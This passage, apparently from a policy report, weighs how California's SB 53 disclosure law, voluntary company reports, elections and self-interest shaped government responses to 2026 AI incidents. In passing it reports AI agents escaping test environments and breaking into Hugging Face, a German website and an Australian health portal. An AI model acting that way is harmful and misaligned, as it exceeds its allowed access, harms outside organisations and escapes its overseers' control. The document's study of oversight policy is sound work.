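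SB 53 required developers to publish safety frameworks and reports on new models. The argument over GPT-5.3-Codex started from these documents and has not led to any announced finding or new rule. OpenAI also reported the Hugging Face breach to the European Commission, though it was doubtful that the law required this.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta voluntarily announced their own incidents during the summer. OpenAI also chose to let METR and Redwood Research investigate and to email the Australians. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI argued in August that such voluntary reports had "proven insufficient", and called for mandatory reporting and a power to investigate serious incidents.

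Some of the information came from outside OpenAI. Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its systems before OpenAI traced it. According to Mission Local, Reuters linked OpenAI in September to a May incident in which agents had hijacked a German website. Australians learned how slowly the news had spread only because a senator asked for the documents.

The second and third groups overlap. Hugging Face already knew someone had attacked it, so OpenAI had reason to fear that others would identify its models if it stayed silent. The Medicare email looks more voluntary, since the agency seems not to have noticed the breach on its own.

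SB 53 did contribute less directly. At the August hearing, legislators could ask a named official whether companies had reported anything, and they learned from his answer which incidents the law failed to cover. OpenAI likewise requested a list of changes to an existing text. The law's critics probably found its failure to apply more useful than any report a company filed under it.

The confidential part of the record is harder to judge. California's emergency office receives summaries of internal-use risks, and these might have influenced Newsom's September order, although nobody has said so. The office has also gained some expertise, since Michael Chen, who co-wrote the Carnegie guide to SB 53, now works there.

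### Other explanations for the response

Rising capabilities explain the year's events better than disclosure laws do. In 2024, eight of California's members of Congress urged Newsom to veto SB 1047, arguing that the concerns behind it were "hypothetical". By 2026, AI agents had broken into an outside company and a government portal, and legislators would have faced pressure to respond even without SB 53. Even so, two of the eight, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, told Mission Local that they did not regret opposing the bill. Khanna still thought that the federal government should regulate AI.

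Public opinion probably also mattered. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, stressed at the White House that the industry needed to build public confidence in its technology, according to Open Magazine. But the effect of opinion is hard to separate from that of the incidents, because people learned about the technology's power and its failures from the same news.

Elections could explain some of the timing. The companies signed the Accord five weeks before the midterm elections, and Wiener was running for Congress when he called in September for frontier companies to slow down. Australia doesn't fit this explanation well, because it does not have to hold a federal election until 2028.

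Self-interest may partly explain OpenAI's conduct. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, discusses the suspicion that the company wants a "regulatory moat", meaning rules that it can afford to follow but smaller competitors cannot. OpenAI had already received bad publicity for its incidents, and stricter rules would make its rivals look for similar problems. Such a motive would not make the proposed amendment bad, but legislators should check whether its narrow definition excludes incidents that OpenAI would rather not report.

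New York's law, the June order and Germany's decision on 8 June to found an AI security institute all came before OpenAI's announcement on 21 July, so none of them can have been a response to it. CGTN (2026) reported that the June order told federal agencies to work with willing companies on software vulnerabilities, and LawAI traces Germany's decision to a commitment from 2024. SB 53's yearly reports to lawmakers cannot have caused any of the year's events, because the first are not due until 2027.

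Showing what did cause a step is much harder. Australia had no law like SB 53, yet it announced a regulator with penalties less than seven weeks after the breach became public. The government had already been tightening its AI rules before the breach became known, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). The breach may only have made an existing plan stricter or faster, so the case does not clearly show that being the victim of an incident matters more than having a disclosure law.

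No one can observe what would have happened if California had regulated first. Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face breach, and a former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that it would have put state policy about two years ahead. The bill's 72-hour reporting duty might well have given California an official report of the breach. It is much less certain that the bill would have prevented the breach, because its yearly audits would have begun only in 2026 and the auditors might not have examined OpenAI's test environments before the agents escaped.
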